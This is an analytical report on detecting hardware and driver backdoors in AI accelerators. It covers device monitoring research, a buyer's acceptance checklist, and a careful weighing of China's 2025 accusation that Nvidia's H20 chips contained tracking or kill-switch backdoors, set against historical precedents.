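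Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a version built into the GPU, which slowed programs by 4.6% on average and 9.2% in the worst case. Those figures come from a simulation based on the GTX 480, a much older GPU, and don't apply to the software version. Both versions assume that the counters are accurate and that the attacker is an ordinary user. A malicious chip, or firmware that controls the counters, could report normal values.

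The other system monitors the connection between a device and its driver. In *Hardware/Software Co-monitoring* (2019), Lei, Cong and colleagues wrote a software model of each device from its specification and ran it alongside the real device. After each driver command, the model worked out every state the device could properly be in, and the system reported an error if the real device was in none of them. The system also checked the driver's commands against rules, such as never writing to a read-only register (a small storage location through which the driver and device communicate).

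Lei and colleagues tested five Ethernet cards and found nine real bugs, three in drivers and six in devices. The system also detected the attacks they simulated, including one in which a malicious network card took over the kernel. They don't give detection or false-alarm rates, so these results can't be compared directly with ShadowScope's. In most tests, the system raised CPU use to 1.2–1.6 times its normal level and memory use to 1.1–1.4 times. Overhead was higher under heavy traffic because the model had to run for every command.

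Applying this to an accelerator would be much harder. The models for the five network cards were about 1,000 to 2,500 lines each, and the cards' makers had published what the devices should do. Nvidia doesn't document most of its GPUs' control registers, so an outsider couldn't write a complete model. The monitor also runs partly in the same kernel as the driver, where a malicious driver could interfere with it.

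Neither system would detect a component that misbehaves only on a rare trigger until the trigger occurs. If the system were running at that moment, ShadowScope might detect a change in a GPU program, and Lei and colleagues' system might detect an improper device state. Both might miss a trojan that quietly copied data already on the accelerator. Such monitoring is therefore more useful when run continuously than as a test before purchase.

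### An acceptance checklist for the buyer

| Check | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the driver's signature, and its checksum from a separate source | Someone altered the package after the maker signed it | A malicious maker, or a thief with the signing key |
| Review the kernel source and install modules built from it | Obvious hidden functions in that version's kernel code | Disguised flaws, a bad compiler, the closed libraries and the firmware |
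| Install on a disposable machine and record new files, programs and connections | Undisclosed activity during the test, such as a program that logs keys | Anything that waits for a trigger |
| Check that secure boot is on and debugging is off, then run attestation | Swapped or unsigned firmware, if the chip is honest and its keys are secret | A backdoor in the maker's firmware, a hardware trojan and a tampered kernel driver |
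| Measure the kernel modules on the host at every start | A later change to the approved driver, if the measuring system is sound | Faults in the driver when the buyer approved it |
| Compare driver and firmware versions with security bulletins | Known flaws that the maker has fixed | Flaws nobody has published |
| Have a laboratory inspect a random sample of chips | Widespread physical changes that the laboratory can recognise | Rare or targeted changes, and a trojan in the original design |
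| Run a long trial on an isolated network, partly with the clock set forward | Misbehaviour that the trial provokes and the monitors can see | Other triggers, including timers inside the chip |

Most buyers can do everything except the source review and the laboratory inspection themselves, and several buyers could share the cost of those two. Each driver update replaces code the buyer has already checked, so the buyer needs to repeat the software checks before installing the update on working servers. The buyer should keep the approved package, its checksum and the attestation results to help investigators determine later whether a suspicious driver or firmware version is the one the buyer accepted.

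## Weigh an accusation: the case of Nvidia's H20

Outsiders can't prove that an accelerator is free of backdoors, so an accusation against one can remain unresolved for years. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 began in July 2025 and was still open in December 2026. Nvidia developed the H20, a cut-down version of the H100, for China after the United States tightened its export rules in late 2023. The Trump administration banned its sale in April 2025 and reversed the ban in July, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

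### What the regulator asked

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia to explain what Geopolitechs translates as "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China, and to submit supporting materials. The CAC said that serious security issues in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light and that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It added that unnamed US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature.

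"Mature" means that Nvidia could build these functions, not that the H20 contains them, but some English reports made the claim stronger. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report in which the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking". Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* says only that the technologies "have matured". Anyone weighing such an accusation should start from the original wording.

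The CAC also asked about vulnerabilities and backdoors together. Nvidia regularly publishes vulnerabilities in its own products, so finding another would address part of the question without showing that anyone had planted a backdoor. Others claimed that the H20 steals data, but the CAC didn't, although it cited China's data-security law.

A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and the largest fine a company would face under the laws cited is 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, according to Geopolitechs. A formal cybersecurity review would be far more serious. The CAC began one on the US memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May, after which some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products. The CAC published no technical details of the problem, so even a formal ruling against the H20 might give outsiders no technical evidence to check.

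### The argument in August 2025

Nvidia denied the accusation on the day of the summons. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily then demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Notebookcheck's *China linked social media account escalates criticism of Nvidia H20 AI chips*.

Some Chinese experts were more careful, describing what would follow if the accusation were true. *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks* (Ma, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes two of them. Pan Helin, who advises the industry ministry, said that real backdoors would be Nvidia's "self-dug grave" because customers everywhere might abandon its chips. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association, said that companies could technically add tracking to chips, but that doing so would destroy Nvidia's business.

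On 5 August, NVIDIA published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the post, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Reber mentions neither China nor the H20. He devotes much of the post to arguing against "pundits and policymakers" who want the US government to require remote controls in chips, so he was addressing Washington as well as Beijing.

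Later that month, Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to Chinese state media, called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and said that consumers could choose not to buy it. The first two complaints are unrelated to spying.

On 22 August, the state broadcaster CCTV divided backdoors into three kinds, as the Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 reported:

- *Built in by the maker.* The manufacturer can control the device by remote command, for example by switching on a camera and uploading the pictures without the user noticing.
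- *Broken into later.* The maker provides remote access, and a third party takes it over because of poor management or a successful attack. CCTV's example was a cyberattack in 2024 that stole trade secrets from a large Chinese energy and data company.
- *Planted secretly.* Criminals tamper with open-source code, software updates or the supply chain. The example was a Chinese smart-television brand that used an altered component from another company, which put millions of sets at risk of leaking data.

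Neither example involves an accelerator, but the distinction is useful because each kind has a different culprit. Nvidia can deny building in a backdoor with more confidence than it can deny that a shipment was tampered with. If someone else had altered the chips without its knowledge, its denial would be honest but wrong.

The same report quotes Yan Huaizhi, a cybersecurity expert, who compared a US backdoor to a seller secretly fitting an "electronic key" to a customer's smart lock. Whoever held the key could open the door at any time or lock the owner out. 許 also found the comparison in a military-affairs column from state radio (*NVIDIA被點名 官媒：美國在晶片留後門如裝電子鑰匙*). The comparison explains what a backdoor is, but it is not evidence that one exists. It also leaves out how the key holder would reach the chip, which matters because an accelerator normally has no network connection of its own.

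### What the accusers said a backdoor could do

The most direct warning about data theft came from an article by Chinese cybersecurity experts in an outlet tied to the CAC. MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025) summarised it on 8 August. The experts also called for stronger reviews to detect backdoors and firmware vulnerabilities in imported chips. The MLex summary mentions no test of an H20. Repeated searches did not find the article itself, so it is unknown whether the experts tested one.

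A longer account comes from 马 and 武 (2025), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少*, a Global Times article that quotes several Chinese security specialists.

| What a backdoor could do | Who said so | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out surveillance, steal data and interfere with AI development | Unnamed experts in the article that MLex summarised | None in the summary |
| Collect specified data and send it back | Ministry of State Security, about foreign chips and devices in general | None |
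| Report location and working hours through code in the driver | Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360 | An explanation of how it could work |
| Cut the chip's power, or upset its voltage or clock speed, on a remote command | Threat-intelligence centre of the security company QiAnXin | A possible circuit design |
| Refuse to start, or run slowly, in the wrong place or without authorisation | The same centre | A possible change to the start-up software |
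| Steal information, force a shutdown and disrupt power or communications | Yan Huaizhi | The comparison with a smart lock |

Neither Zhou nor QiAnXin cites a test of an H20. Their suggestions help defenders decide what to look for, and Zhou's point about drivers agrees with what defenders already know. Malicious code is easy to hide in a complex driver, and a new version can add code that nobody has reviewed.

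### From antitrust to the H200

Beijing discouraged H20 purchases without publicly ruling on whether the chip had a backdoor. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had sent notices to a range of companies. The advice against buying was strongest for government and national-security work. According to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, the Wall Street Journal reported that China was reviewing the security of Nvidia's processors. Nvidia told some suppliers to stop making H20 parts, according to US media reports that 許 cites.

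On 15 September, China's market regulator made a preliminary antitrust finding against Nvidia, accusing it of not fully meeting conditions the regulator had set in 2020 (Fortune, 2025). The finding did not concern backdoors, though a reader who saw only that "China had ruled against Nvidia" might think it did.

The most useful technical result of the dispute may be a security standard for AI accelerators in data centres, which the Cyber Security Association of China (CSAC) issued in November 2025 and which took effect on 28 May 2026. Ma notes that CSAC had called for a review of Intel's products in 2024. The standard, *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), doesn't name Nvidia. Its long list of drafters includes Huawei and Cambricon, which make competing chips, and a company from Zhou's 360 group.

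A chip that meets the standard must offer a way to close its debugging interfaces, reject altered firmware updates and block a return to older firmware. It must not have an interface that lets someone bypass its protections and read its internal memory. To test the last requirement, an examiner scans the chip for interfaces and tries to get data through them without authorisation. This test could find an exposed maintenance port but would miss a circuit that responds only to a secret pattern. The standard recommends, but does not require, that the chip check its firmware at every start.

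CSAC requires each chip to have a unique identifier and recommends an identity certificate based on a hardware root of trust. A delay-based location check uses the same features. A signing key in the H20 is therefore hard to treat as suspicious in itself, since Chinese accelerators are supposed to have an identity too.

The H20 mattered less after December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China. US officials approved sales of about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Nvidia was selling only small numbers of H200s because Beijing had been slow to approve purchases. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional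 push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that in August 2026 Nvidia put its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres at near zero.

Location tracking moved closer to normal practice when Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some overseas cloud providers, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports. The CAC was right about the direction of US policy, but that doesn't show that the H20s it asked about in 2025 could report their location. By December 2026, no published CAC finding on the H20 had come to light.

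### Location tracking: feasible, but not shown in the H20

Code in the driver could reveal the location of a server with an H20 without any change to the chip. It could send out the host's network address, or pass a timed challenge to the chip and return its signed answer. Zhou suggested that the driver could use nearby Wi-Fi networks, but that method would suit a laptop better than a data-centre server.

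Satellite signals could hardly reach a chip inside a metal rack in a shielded building, as readers who commented on Schneier's post pointed out, but a network address or a timed reply could help locate it without a satellite. Their better objection is that a military user would keep the machine off the internet, so it could report nothing. Tracking would therefore be less useful against the users Washington worries about most, but commercial data centres would remain exposed.

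Notebookcheck says that the H20 has no hardware tracking module but gives no source. Even if this is correct, it doesn't rule out a location check, which needs only a signing key and some host software.

The best new evidence about what Nvidia can do comes from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act. He said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" about the tracking that the bill calls for. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

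Foster's account supports the CAC's statement that the technology was mature. It also suggests that Nvidia would still have had to implement the checks, which is some evidence that its chips didn't already have a working tracking function. Beijing could answer that a company wouldn't tell a congressman about a secret function, and no public evidence rules that out.

### Remote shutdown needs a trigger, but no data has to leave

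According to 马 and 武, Foster also wanted to stop chips from starting if they had no export licence. QiAnXin's suggested change to the start-up software would work in much the same way. Its other design, a circuit that cuts the power on command, would be harder to find because it would do nothing until the command arrived.

One reader of Schneier's blog asked how a command could reach a GPU that doesn't handle networking. The driver or ordinary data could deliver it. In LeMay and Gunter's experiment, a hidden pattern in an image activated a malicious circuit. An air gap would block a remote sender, but not a command hidden in a file that staff carried inside, or a timer in the chip.

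Another design would make the chip stop unless it regularly received permission to continue. This would stop chips even on isolated machines, so every customer with such a machine would soon notice. A buyer can test for this cheaply in a long offline trial. If the chip keeps running, the buyer can rule out a short permission period, but not a dormant power-cutting circuit.

No H20 is known to have shut down on command, but this is weak evidence that the chip has no kill switch. Anyone who had one would have good reason to save it, since using it widely would expose it.

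### Data theft: the most serious claim has the least support

An H20 already holds prompts and model weights in readable form, but it would need help from another component to send them anywhere.

The evidence offered for this claim is thin. The Ministry of State Security described foreign devices in general, and the CCTV examples concern other companies' products. Schneier's readers quoted Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, as "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor because the Chinese announcement lacked detail. His objection to the announcement is fair, but a vague accusation can still be true, and an intelligence agency may have reasons to withhold what it knows.

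A stronger objection is that nobody has published records of suspicious traffic from H20s. Chinese companies had been using the chips since 2024, and the Chinese government can monitor the country's international internet links better than any outsider. If many H20 servers had been sending out documents or model weights, somebody would probably have recorded the unexplained transfers and could have published their destinations without revealing how the monitoring worked. The lack of such records is evidence against large thefts from many machines. It is much weaker evidence against the theft of a few encryption keys, or against an untriggered backdoor aimed at one laboratory.

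### What each side has right

Beijing had reasons to ask. The US government's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons, recommended using "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably read "existing" as a hint that the chips already had such features. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had also said that allowing H20 sales would keep China "addicted" to US technology, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. Such a remark can make a buyer think about what the seller might do later.

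Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Chinese press that most of the H20's design is secret and that its key drivers and firmware are closed, so outsiders can't verify Nvidia's denial quickly. He is right about the chip and the firmware, but Nvidia publishes its Linux kernel modules, and Chinese experts could examine those without its help.

Nvidia's defence is also serious. Nobody has publicly produced firmware, recorded traffic or an altered H20 that shows a backdoor. Reber argues that a built-in remote control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (also reported by Dataconomy, 2025), because anyone who learned how to use it could attack every customer. Nvidia would risk most of its business for a backdoor that would mainly benefit the US government.

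But a commercial motive can't settle the matter, since a government might compel a company or alter its products without telling it. The accusers also have a commercial motive, because Chinese chipmakers gain if customers distrust Nvidia. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, cited by Notebookcheck, thinks Beijing was using Nvidia's hardware in its bargaining with Washington. Beijing's refusal to buy many H200s is equally consistent with a genuine security fear and a policy of supporting domestic chips.

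### Four precedents and how people proved them

| Case | Allegation | Best public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper Chip, 1993 | The US government could decrypt calls that the chip protected | The government's own announcement | Undisputed |
| Crypto AG, from 1970 | The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of cipher machines and weakened its products | Internal intelligence histories that journalists obtained, then a Swiss parliamentary inquiry | Established in 2020 |
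| NSA interception | The NSA opened shipments of network equipment, added implants and sent them on | An internal NSA document with photographs | Widely accepted after its publication in 2014 |
| Supermicro, 2018 | Chinese agents added tiny chips to server boards during manufacture | Anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report | Disputed, with no implant published |

NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. The chip's best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze of AT&T found in 1994, was in the access the government had reserved for itself. Only a 16-bit checksum, with 65,536 possible values, protected the data that let officials find a chip's key. A user could forge that data and keep using the encryption while locking the government out. The flaw is good evidence that built-in access is hard to engineer safely, but not that such access lets strangers into every device.

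Crypto AG is the strongest precedent for doubting a maker's denial. It sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments and rejected suspicions for decades, although exposure would have ruined its reputation. Pan's and Xiang's argument that a backdoor would destroy Nvidia's business would have applied to Crypto AG too. The important difference is that intelligence agencies owned Crypto AG, whereas Nvidia is a public company with many shareholders and far more engineers who would have to keep the secret.

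The NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked show a different route, in which staff intercepted parcels, including Cisco equipment, without needing the manufacturer's cooperation. This is the kind of backdoor that CCTV describes as planted, and it is why 马 and 武 warn that the maker may not know about it. Finding an implant in one H20 therefore wouldn't prove that Nvidia had put it there.

Bloomberg's Supermicro report was much more specific than anything published about the H20. It described the component, the supposed culprits and some of the affected companies, and cited 17 unnamed people. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it in detail, and US and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's denials. Outside investigators hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but years later nobody had produced one of the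 chips for independent examination. The report remains unproven, and the H20 accusation, which has no named witness to a backdoor, is further from proof.

Ma and Wu give two more examples. In 2017, researchers at a Russian security company found an undocumented bit in the firmware of Intel's Management Engine, a small controller inside Intel's chipsets. QiAnXin's centre suggests that the NSA had Intel put it there as a "backdoor switch". Outsiders could confirm that the bit exists, but it turns the controller off, which reduces what a spy could do through it. Zhou also says that US agents broke into a hard-disk company and put malicious code in new drives. In 2015, Kaspersky reported a similar case, in which malware rewrote the firmware of several makers' drives. Its evidence came from infected computers and didn't show that the drives had left the factory infected.

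### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is useful if it would be much less likely to exist were the accusation false. Bayes' rule updates the odds that an accusation is true by multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. If someone starts with an illustrative 1% chance that a chip has a backdoor, evidence that is twice as likely if the accusation is true raises this to about 2%, while evidence that is 100 times as likely raises it to about 50%. The calculation shows why several weak arguments from the same news reports add so little.

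| Rank | Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Captured traffic, traced to the component | Data or a location report actually left the host | Ordinary telemetry can look similar, and another program may have sent it |
| 2 | Firmware or driver analysis that others can repeat | The product contains the function | The function may be a flaw or a forgotten test feature |
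| 3 | An implant that independent laboratories have examined | Someone altered that machine | It may be a single case, and the culprit may not be the maker |
| 4 | Insider documents | Who ordered the operation and why | They may be forged, or describe a plan that nobody carried out |
| 5 | Capability alone | The act is possible | The same is true of many innocent products |
| 6 | Motive alone | Someone would benefit | Accusers have motives too |

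This order suits someone deciding whether a host is leaking data. Documents deserve more weight when the question is whether the maker intended the leak, because code rarely reveals intent. Documents proved the cases of Crypto AG and the NSA's interceptions, although the NSA evidence also included photographs of staff opening a shipment. An authenticated document as detailed as those could outrank a doubtful traffic recording.

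Nothing published about the H20 reaches the first four ranks. Location tracking is at rank 5, with unusually good evidence for the capability, because the chip generation can sign a challenge and a congressman says Nvidia told him it could meet the bill's requirements. Remote shutdown is lower within rank 5, because QiAnXin offers possible designs but nobody has demonstrated one on an Nvidia accelerator. The data theft claim ranks slightly above motive alone, because researchers have shown parts of what a thief would need on other devices. A recording of one unexplained transfer from an H20 server, which other laboratories could reproduce, would support this claim more than all the statements of August 2025.
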